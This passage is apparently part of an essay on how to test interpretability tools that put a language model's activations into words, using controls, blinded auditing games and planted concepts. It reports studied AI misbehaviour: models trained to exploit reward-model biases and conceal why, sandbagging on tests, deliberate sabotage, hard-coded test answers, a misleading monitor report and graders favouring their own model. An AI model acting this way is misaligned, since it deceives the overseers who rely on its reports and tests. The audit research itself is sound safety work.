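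The any-layer rule has a reasonable purpose, since nobody knows in advance where the information will be readable. A fairer procedure would choose the layers on one set of questions and report the score on another, or give every baseline the same number of attempts. Either could change the results considerably. On the earlier questions about currencies, athletes and so on, Patchscopes averaged 0.38 under the any-layer rule. When Li and colleagues took the activation only from layer 15 and inserted it at a single layer, the average was about 0.10. Some of that drop may come from a poor pair of layers. But layer 15 itself doesn't obviously explain it, because the LatentQA decoder's average fell only from 0.64 to 0.61 when it was restricted to that layer.

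Automatic word matching can also create false successes. With Ministral, Patchscopes scored just above zero on the fictional facts, which would have been impressive if it were real. Li and colleagues checked the answer responsible and found that the right string of letters had appeared by accident inside a longer word.

### Flagging a transcript for any of 50 tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar rule to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each one, and had another model check the descriptions for signs of suspicion. If the checker flagged any of the 50, they counted the whole transcript as showing suspicion.

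Suppose the checker wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of descriptions. The chance that it doesn't flag a given description is 0.999. If errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of the 50 is 0.999⁵⁰, or 0.951. The chance that it wrongly flags the transcript is therefore

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent per description, it would be 39 per cent.

The errors are probably not independent, because whatever misleads the checker once in a transcript may mislead it again. That makes the rate per transcript lower than it would be if they were independent. The rate per transcript can't exceed 50 times the rate per description, and it would be 0.1 per cent if the checker always got either all of a transcript's descriptions wrong or none of them.

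The best way to find the real false-positive rate is to run the whole procedure on transcripts where the correct answer should be no. Fraser-Taliente et al. did this with 50 transcripts of their colleagues using Claude for programming, and the rule flagged two. They treat this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. Both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations, so the flags look more like a response to the topic than random errors. The estimate is also rough, since two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent.

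The rate also depends on how many tokens researchers check. With the same 0.1 per cent error rate and independent errors, checking 200 tokens per transcript would wrongly flag 18 per cent of transcripts. Comparisons between groups of transcripts are therefore fair only if researchers check the same number of tokens in each transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this. They also call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare conditions.

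Checking more tokens reduces the risk of missing a brief signal. If only 20 tokens in a response of 4,000 carry signs of suspicion, a random sample of 50 has about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one. Requiring several flagged tokens rather than one would reduce false alarms but miss more brief signals. Researchers can't choose sensibly between these rules without transcripts for which they know the right answer.

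### Layers and repeated descriptions

Reading a single layer avoids the problem of multiple attempts, but that layer may be the wrong one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Descriptions from an autoencoder just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model biases, but those from two-thirds of the way through didn't, although they often mentioned specific things the model was biased towards.

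If an analyst had looked only at the later layer, the absence of any mention of reward models would have been weak evidence that the model wasn't thinking about them. The researchers' choice of the layer that worked depended partly on earlier work, which had already located a feature for reward-model bias near it. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would have to search, and each extra layer they checked would add another chance of finding a false claim. Mentions of reward models also jumped about halfway through the autoencoder's training for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, so stopping at a different point could have changed what they found.

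Descriptions of the same activation can differ, so in the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged the effects of five descriptions and repeated the whole procedure ten times. A reader with several descriptions of an activation can tell a claim that appears in nearly all of them from one that appears only once.

Sampling more descriptions also makes it easier to find whatever the analyst is looking for. In the parcel example, suppose the verbalizer mentions suspicion in 5 per cent of its descriptions of complaints, regardless of the activation. With 20 descriptions, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The analyst should report how many of the 20 descriptions mention suspicion, and how many do so for the unsuspicious complaint. If the counts are 12 and 11, the claim is stable, but it probably comes from the verbalizer's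 tendency to mention suspicion whatever the activation.

### Choosing a control

Each of these controls changes a different part of the procedure, so passing one is no substitute for another.

| Control | Fault it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Train the decoder on random labels | The decoder can succeed by memorising | Whether it did so on the real labels, or whether the target uses the information |
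| Randomise the target's weights | The result needs nothing that the target learned | Whether information is absent when the scores are equal |
| Use noise or an unrelated activation | The decoder can answer without the right activation | Whether a readout that passes adds anything to the input text |
| Make the decoder write without the correct earlier words | The evaluation supplied part of the answer | Where the words came from if it still succeeds |
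| Give baselines the same attempts and scoring rule | The rule rewards lucky guesses | Which of the correct answers were lucky |
| Run the full procedure on known negatives | False alarms build up over layers, tokens or samples | How often the procedure misses real cases |
| Sample several descriptions of one activation | A claim was an accident of word choice | Whether a claim that recurs is true |

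Researchers also have to decide how demanding a negative control should be. Pure noise is easy to produce, but a verbalizer was probably never trained on anything like it and may output nonsense. Almost any real activation would then look informative by comparison. An activation from an unrelated text is usually a harder test, because the verbalizer can produce a plausible description from it.

In Heap and colleagues' experiments, randomised networks that still processed real words scored about as well as the trained network. If the researchers had used only the noise control, which scored near chance, the trained network's high scores would have looked like good evidence of learned concepts.

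## What the analyst adds, and how audits can be blinded

Stacy's mother turned "IMSNOS" into "I miss nose" after the typing had stopped. An analyst can complete a readout in the same way, and controls on the decoder won't detect this, because the analyst supplies the missing words. The analyst chooses which tokens to look at, decides whether a loose phrase counts as a hit, and stops looking once the output seems to make sense.

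### Answers that fit almost anything

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues queried an oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning about geometry, physics, logic and other subjects. A Claude Opus model classified 49.4 per cent of the answers as vague or generic.

One target was working out which of three people were liars, and had begun to doubt that the puzzle had a unique solution. The oracle's answer was that the model was uncertain "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions". That is true, but so it would be of almost anyone stuck on a logic puzzle. Someone who has just read the transcript will read the doubt about uniqueness into the answer. A fairer test would give a reader the answer along with several transcripts and ask which one it came from. An answer that fits 30 of the 33 pieces of reasoning rules out only three.

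Asking for more detail doesn't solve the problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles tend to invent details when researchers push them to be specific. Bazzani and Mossing found that training a verbalizer against false claims can make its output vague again.

A lenient marking rule can also credit a verbalizer with more than it detected. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems without writing out its working, then asked a judge whether the verbalizer's description mentioned a technique, such as Vieta's formula. The judge accepted any technique that was plausible given the problem and the target's answer, so a verbalizer that had recognised only the type of problem could pass.

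Even specific correct answers need to be reported with the number of attempts. Jakkli and colleagues questioned their oracle about 2,300 places where a model changed course in its reasoning. About 230 answers were correct and specific, and about 100 remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. Those 100 would look very convincing if they were published without the rest.

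Claims about what a model suspects are especially easy to over-read. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, their grader counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as signs of suspicion. That phrase could mean that the model believed it was being tested, or only that it recognised the style of SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding problems. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), takes the stronger meaning and reports that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26 per cent of these problems.

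Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97 per cent agreement with the grader. This shows that the grader applied their standard consistently, but it doesn't show that the standard separates suspicion from recognition. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, and the measured awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven. But the rewriting also removed the exam format, so the measure should fall whether it tracks suspicion or recognition.

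### A deceptive answer, if you read the right token

An analyst's choice of which token to examine can change the finding. When Opus 4.6 answered 491 even though a rigged tool had returned 492, a verbalizer applied to the token after "491" produced the sentence "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." An analyst who examined only that token would report that the model was lying to its user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no references to deception in the tokens before the answer, and concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

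The Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, gives an earlier account of the case. The researchers first used sparse autoencoder features, found some for bugs and deception, and began to suspect intent. They could have stopped at that coherent and alarming story, but they went on to make the attribution graph. In it, the 491 that the model had already computed outweighed the tool's 492.

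The card describes the graph first, then brings in the verbalizer to corroborate that the model associated its answer with deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the evidence in the opposite order: the descriptions suggest the explanation, and the graph validates it. Write-ups often reorder the work, which isn't dishonest, but the order matters for judging the verbalizer. Someone who has already seen the graph knows which descriptions to treat as the theme and which to dismiss as noise. A colleague should therefore read the descriptions and write down an explanation before seeing the graph, to show what the descriptions contribute.

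Choosing tokens at random means the analyst doesn't decide which ones to examine, but it can miss things. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in the model's written responses than in descriptions of 50 random tokens. The written suspicion took up only a small part of each long response, and even descriptions of tokens next to it didn't mention it.

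### Auditing games

A blind audit is a message-passing test of the whole investigation, including both the analyst and the tools. One group trains a behaviour into a model, and a second group investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is.

Marks and colleagues ran a blinded audit with four human teams in 2025. They first trained the target model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

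Marks and colleagues studied techniques that included sparse autoencoders and ways of making the model write as someone other than the assistant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success depended heavily on access to the training data. The game is therefore good evidence that people who don't know the answer can find a hidden objective when they can search the training data, and weaker evidence that they can read it from activations.

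Blinding prevents analysts from using what they already know about a model's biases to interpret its features. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B. Making the original target write in other roles had revealed something about reward-model biases in up to 11.4 per cent of samples, but the same method revealed almost nothing in the rebuilt model. However, the researchers, who knew what the biases were, looked through the 20 most active sparse autoencoder features and found one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias. In the ordinary Llama model, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so a blinded team might well have passed over it. The researchers say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

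A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can investigate instead, so the same game can be repeated with different tools.

AuditBench does this on a larger scale. Its 56 target models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two methods of training them into Llama 3.3 70B, and two kinds of subsequent training against confession. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a target and makes ten predictions, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, agents succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which uses another model to write passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or change activations helped on some of the easier targets, but slightly lowered the average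 success rate on targets with the stronger training against confession.

Some failures came from the agent's interpretation rather than the tool. One target wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the answers. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never found the behaviour. Another target's replies became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Agents read summaries that described this but reported sycophancy instead. Other failures came from the tool. Steering a target's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and agents with that tool succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time.

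An auditor that makes ten predictions about a target could get some right by luck. A mismatched trial, in which the grader scores the predictions about one target against the hidden behaviour of another, could measure how much luck contributes. AuditBench has a more basic gap as a test of auditors. All 56 of its models have something to find, so it doesn't penalise an agent that would accuse any model of something.

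### Auditing models with nothing hidden

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, from innocent ones. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models harmless oddities such as double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It caught one, missed the other and flagged all three innocent models.

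The investigators classified one model out of five correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger without examining any would have got two right. The first team had designed the oddities to cause confusion, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary models may be much lower. Still, the result shows how readily investigators who expect to find something will treat strangeness as evidence of it. In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

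Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two others without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the five models. The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each innocent model. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average.

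The game was easy because the saboteurs made no effort to hide. Even so, the innocent models raised some red flags, and one of them had written a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor. The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The human found the others by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This method is highly selective, but it was fair here because the auditor could also read the innocent models' worst transcripts. An analyst who picks the most suspicious descriptions of an activation could also find suspicious ones for a model that has nothing to hide.

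Neither game tested a verbalizer, but both show how an audit can measure false alarms and why finding a problem in a model that has one isn't enough.

### Who knew what in the autoencoder audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoder on the target from the 2025 game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They gave an auditing agent different combinations of tools: conversation with the target, the autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. The agent had to find the root cause of the target's odd behaviour and list as many quirks as possible. It won if it established in its report that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

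In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of activations across the response, and found one that mentioned "known reward model biases". Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder but no training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

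| Party | What it knew or held at the start | How that could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | That the target was misaligned, but not the 2025 paper | It would look for a root cause in any model |
| Researchers | The secret, and where earlier work had located a related feature | They could read the layer where the secret was easiest to find |
| Grader (Claude Opus 4.6) | The secret and the rubric | It could treat a vague report as a hit |
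| Verbalizer | Weights copied from the target, which had learned the secret | It could mention the secret without reading it from an activation |

The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the paper about the game. It may still have guessed the answer from general knowledge that models sometimes exploit their reward models. But the same agent won less than 3 per cent of the time without the autoencoder, so its own knowledge can't explain most of the difference.

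The grading is harder to assess. The researchers started from an earlier rubric and found that it gave too little credit to reports that used the target's internal states, instead of its training data, as evidence of what it knew, so they added a clause to credit that evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, froze it and applied it to every run.

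Freezing the rubric prevented later adjustments in favour of a preferred tool. The new clause is reasonable too, since a report shouldn't lose for reaching the right answer by a new route. It also applied to sparse autoencoders, which gained nothing from it because they revealed individual biases but not the general idea. However, the researchers wrote the clause after seeing how reports like these scored, and it favours the kind of evidence that their new tool supplies. They could address this by publishing the win rates under both rubrics and calibrating on reports left out of the results.

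A report that quotes descriptions of activations reveals which tool the agent had, so the grader can't be fully blind, unlike the judges in some tests of facilitated communication. An editor could hide this by replacing each quotation with a plain statement of the conclusion. Labels alone can influence an AI grader. In an experiment described in Anthropic's system card, graders scored the safety of transcripts that they believed came from Claude or from another company's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more favorable scores to transcripts they believed were Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of ten.

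The autoencoder's benefit was also narrow. It did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. When agents could search the documents that had taught the target about the biases, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it did not help. Every run investigated the same misaligned model, so the win rates don't show how often an agent with an autoencoder would accuse an ordinary Haiku 3.5 of exploiting its reward model.

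### A verbalizer that started with the secret

The autoencoder was trained on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, which had already learned from them. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions explicitly named the Oxford study.

On the favourable reading, an audit should work this way. An auditor of a real model would also start from a copy, including whatever the model had learned, because the aim is to uncover what it hides. The target hid its objective in conversation, and nobody told the auditing agent what it was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the autoencoder's training drew out information in the target that it wouldn't state. If so, it hardly matters to the auditor which copy revealed the objective.

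The other reading is that the verbalizer supplied the secret from its own weights, and the activation conveyed little more than the topic of AI assistants and their goals. The audit would then show that the knowledge was somewhere in the weights, but not that the target was using it when it added the chocolate. This could lead to a false accusation. Suppose a developer trained a model on the Oxford documents but never taught it to exploit the biases. A verbalizer copied from that model would have the same knowledge, and might describe the model's innocent recipes in the same incriminating terms.

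Some of the audit's results count against the strongest version of this second reading. Mentions of reward-model biases were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, where earlier work had often found related features. Autoencoders for a later layer did not mention reward models, although copying the target would have given their verbalizers the same secret. If the weights alone were responsible, the layer and token should matter less. The activation evidently had some influence, but it may only have prompted the verbalizer to recall what was already in its weights.

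An experiment on other models shows that a verbalizer can reveal a secret it was never trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders made for four open models to versions of those models trained to conceal a secret word. For each prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and gave the verbalizer the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models. The verbalizers came from the original models, so their own training could not have indicated which word was secret.

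This makes the favourable reading more plausible. But a single common word is much simpler than a hidden objective, and the subtraction removes most of what the two models share. A verbalizer from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 could write "reward model bias" but could hardly name a study that exists only in the target's training documents.

Two swaps would help settle whether the message in the autoencoder audit came from the target's activations or from the verbalizer. First, researchers could give the existing verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the accusation still appears, the verbalizer can produce it without a guilty target. Second, they could give the target's activations to a verbalizer made from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the accusation appears in that test, the activations can convey it to a verbalizer that lacks the secret. Both could happen, in which case the auditor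 would need to compare how often the accusation appears in each test.

### Leads and confirmations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses and then checking these with other methods. Their best example is the Russian replies, which also show how much interpretation a useful lead can need. The user's message, which was entirely in English, began, "Mom is sleeping in the next room". At the word "next", the verbalizer wrote, wrongly, that "the text opens with Russian". A few words later, at "sitting", it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian.

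The researchers ignored the literal errors and took the recurring idea seriously. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same word, "next". They then found the faulty, half-translated training examples.

The faulty examples are real whether or not the verbalizer read anything from the activation. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the Russian replies. The feature is evidence that the activation carried something about Russia before the word "vodka" appeared. Neither finding establishes that the verbalizer got the idea of a translated message from the activation. According to the system card, the verbalizer used in that investigation began as an early version of Opus 4.6, so it may have learned from the same faulty data to infer that English messages came from Russian speakers.

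Confirming a lead therefore doesn't establish who authored it, just as solid evidence of abuse would not have shown who typed an allegation. It also doesn't make the description accurate. "The text opens with Russian" was false but useful as a lead, an example of what Šekrst and Geld call identifying without explaining.

In the tool-result case, the attribution graph showed where the answer came from, but not whether the model regarded it as deceptive. To judge that, Anthropic relied on the features and descriptions after the answer, and on what the model wrote when sampled in the user's role, such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This evidence suggests that the model represented the mismatch, but it could have done so without judging itself deceptive.

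A confirmed lead shows that the method can produce a good lead, but not how often it does, because published case studies tend to be the ones that worked. Suppose an audit team follows up 20 leads from a verbalizer and confirms four. If it publishes only those four, the method looks perfect, although only a fifth of its leads were confirmed. The method might still be worth the effort, but it might not be if an analyst with only the transcripts would also have confirmed four out of 20. To find out, auditors would have to write down every lead before checking it, and have someone without the verbalizer do the same.

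## Tests that plant a known state in the model

Howard Shane could check Betsy Wheaton's answers because he had chosen the pictures. A researcher who reads an ordinary activation has no known answer to check the readout against. Researchers can create one by planting a state, such as a concept or a secret, in the target model and keeping it out of both the input text and the verbalizer's training. The verbalizer is then like a facilitator who hasn't seen the picture shown to the client. If its readouts name the planted state more often than guessing would, the information must have come through the activations.

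Tests with planted states have produced the best evidence that some readouts come from the target model. Researchers plant a state by adding numbers to the model's activations while it runs, or by training the model in advance.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could report a concept that he had added to their activations. For each of 50 words, he took the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The result is a direction, *d*, that stands roughly for the concept of bread. He then added it to the model's activations at one layer:

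a′ = a + s · d

where *s* is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. It never mentioned bread. The target was reporting on itself, so no separate verbalizer could have supplied the answer.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never reported one. If the true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, 100 trials would produce no false alarms only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so luck doesn't explain the difference.

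An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Opus 4.1 noticed random directions only when they were as large as a concept injected at four times the usual strength, and then only 9 in 100 of them. In another experiment, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. When asked, Opus 4.1 could often both copy out the sentence and name the concept, so the injection had not just overwritten the text.

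The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised anything.

### Noticing an injection and naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent. Qwen named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time and Llama at most 13 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50.

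When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whichever concept had been injected. The injection caused the "yes" in those answers, but "apple" came from the model's own habits.

A model may name the right concept without recognising it, because adding the bread direction makes the model more likely to write "bread" in answer to almost anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) checks for the same problem in models that process images as well as text, using a prompt that asks for the first word that comes to mind and doesn't mention injected thoughts. Of the models that followed this instruction, only Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept more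 often when asked about its thoughts.

In either case, "bread" came from the injection, since nothing else in the experiment could have supplied it. But the distinction matters for other kinds of state. A direction for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", while a doubt about a tool's output might affect what the model does next without making it more likely to write "doubt".

A "yes" may also reflect a general tendency to say yes. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, Lederman and Mahowald asked it under injection whether it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes 29 per cent of the time. It said yes 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for real injections at those layers, but high enough to account for some of the apparent successes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*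 (2026) avoids this bias by having the model choose among ten positions and "none", so a tendency to say yes can't improve its score.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection into the activations, pushes the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Their reports seem to track whether something is unusual, whatever the cause. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found no false alarms across a variety of prompts and concluded that no single linear bias explains the detection.

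This dispute is mainly about whether the models introspect, which takes more to establish than authorship. An alarm that goes off for anything unusual still depends on the activations, but an analyst can't use it to find out what they contain.

A model's report can reflect a planted state and also include an invented explanation for it. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally it called the answer an accident. If he had injected the direction for "bread" before the forced answer, it accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the direction after the answer did not have this effect.

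### A pirate too faint to show in the text

Separate verbalizers can detect injected concepts too. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues added a pirate direction to a target model at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the model replied with "Ahoy, matey!", and at 1 its output became a string of fours. At 0.15, the text was almost the same as usual, and a language model given the text detected no change. But the activation oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean".

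Neither the text nor questions such as "What is the model thinking about?" mentioned the sea, so text inversion and leading questions are poor explanations for the oracle's answers about it. However, Jakkli and colleagues don't quote the oracle's answers at strength 0, which would show whether it sometimes mentions the sea anyway. They also tested only one direction.

Bazzani and Mossing tested natural language autoencoders for Qwen3-8B by injecting each of 58 concepts at layer 12 and giving the verbalizer activations from several layers. The verbalizer named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, even though it had been trained on layer 24. A planted state can evidently become harder to read as it passes through the model. Training the verbalizer to avoid false claims also made it somewhat less sensitive to injected concepts.

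### Secrets that appear in no prompt

An injected direction lasts only as long as someone keeps adding it, but training can give a model a secret that affects all its conversations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes how to do this with the guessing game Taboo. Another language model generated the training conversations, in which an assistant gives hints about a word and the user never guesses it. The word never appears in the training data, so the model being trained has to infer it from the hints. The researchers trained 20 models this way, each with a different common noun as its secret.

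Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on models like these and on two other kinds of secret-keeping model from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The prompts asked for the secret outright, with demands such as "Just spell the secret word for me, letter by letter," which the targets had learned to refuse. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, so their training gave them no information about which secret each target held.

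The fourth task used models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent then used the oracle's answers to work out what the fine-tuning was about.

| Task | What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Best earlier method that reads activations | Compared with the best method that only prompts the model |
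|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | The secret word | 21% | 4% | As good or better |
| User gender | The gender the model assumes the user has | 97% | Lower | As good or better |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt | 59% | 52% | Worse |
| Harmful advice | The topic of the fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 | Slightly better |

The Taboo score looks low, but it is strong evidence. Suppose the oracle's answers did not depend on the activations, and let *p(w)* be how often it answers with the word *w*. Each word is correct for only one of the 20 models, so if every model gets the same number of prompts, the oracle's expected score is

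Σ p(w) / 20

summed over the 20 secret words. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1/20, or 5 per cent, however good the oracle is at guessing which nouns people choose as secrets. A score of 21 per cent is well above that limit, while the earlier method's 4 per cent is not.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on which activations it receives. On Taboo, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 4.4 per cent when given activations from the whole prompt and 21.6 per cent when given only one, from the start of the assistant's turn. An auditor who didn't already know the secret couldn't have calculated these scores to choose between the two.

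The gender result is far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give if both genders were equally common. The side-constraint result is less convincing as a test of authorship. The secret instruction is in the prompt in base64, a standard encoding that any computer can reverse, so an oracle might recover some of the encoded text and decode it. Karvonen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 trim the oracle's conversational answers to the phrase the scoring required. Anthropic notes that this was the one task where prompting the target worked better, because the right prompt could make it reveal the instruction.

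On the harmful-advice task, a score of 2 means the agent identified the topic but did not identify anything wrong with the advice. Higher scores may not have been possible, since most of these models behaved normally outside their topic. The earlier method did equally well but needed tuning over about 100 trial runs, while the oracle needed no tuning.

The Taboo result does not show whether the oracle read the secret word from the target's activations or inferred it from related concepts. If a target has learned to hint at "moon", its activations might represent night, orbits and tides, and the oracle might work out the word from those. The information would still have come from the target, but the oracle would have drawn the conclusion. The same worry applies to an oracle that works out that a user is Irish before the target has done so.

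Natural language autoencoders help check whether a reading depends on the question, because nobody asks them for a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies verbalizers made for four original models to 12 Taboo versions of those models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions stated the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's training could have singled out that word.

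### A belief that nobody can check

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to plant cleanly. In one transcript from the test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model never questioned in its reasoning whether the scenario was real, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The description can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody can observe what the model believed.

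Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that ought to make the belief stronger or weaker, and checked whether their measure moved in the right direction. They used three manipulations:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.
- They added or subtracted a direction for being tested. They got it by comparing activations on a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing with those on a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
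- They made the prompts more realistic. The measure never rose, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

The comparison with real use is suggestive, but evaluations differ from ordinary conversations in wording as well as in what the model might believe about them. The realistic rewrites don't separate these differences, because they removed the exam format along with the reason for suspicion. The 5 per cent threshold is also close to the rough noise floor of 2 in 50 (4 per cent) from the programming transcripts, so evaluations just over it may not differ from ordinary use.

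Adding and subtracting a direction is the best of the three tests because it leaves the prompt unchanged. If the direction had no effect, the three rates for an evaluation (with the direction subtracted, unchanged and added) would fall in the expected order one time in six. Six independent evaluations would all do so about once in 47,000 attempts. A general disturbance doesn't explain the result either, because adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects.

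But this is a message-passing test of the verbalizer. The researchers put "this is a test" into the activations at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, and it appeared in the descriptions. The verbalizer would pass even if the planted direction represented only the topic of testing and the model believed nothing about its own situation. The result supports the claim that the descriptions track something about tests in the activations, but it is weaker evidence that what they track is a belief.

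Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their conclusion to the direction of change. A measured rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model thinks it is in an evaluation 20 per cent of the time.

### Rewriting a description to change the model

Researchers can also work in the other direction, by editing a description and seeing whether the target's behaviour changes to match. This is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got Opus 4.6 to rhyme with "mouse" or "house" when it had been about to write "rabbit". If *z* is the original description, *z′* the edited one and *R* the reconstructor, the edit gives a direction

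Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

which they added to the target's activation at the end of the poem's first line:

a′ = a + α‖a‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α is a strength the researchers choose. If the activation has length 10 and α is 0.5, the added list has length 5, however much the two reconstructions differed. The description therefore determines the direction of the added list but not its length. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions once α reached 0.5, though the intended rhyme did not always replace it.

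A successful edit proves that the direction can change what the model writes, but not that the original description was right. The researchers could have written both descriptions themselves, one about a rabbit and one about a mouse, without running the verbalizer. If the difference between those steered the model equally well, the experiment would not show whether the verbalizer had read a plan from the activation.

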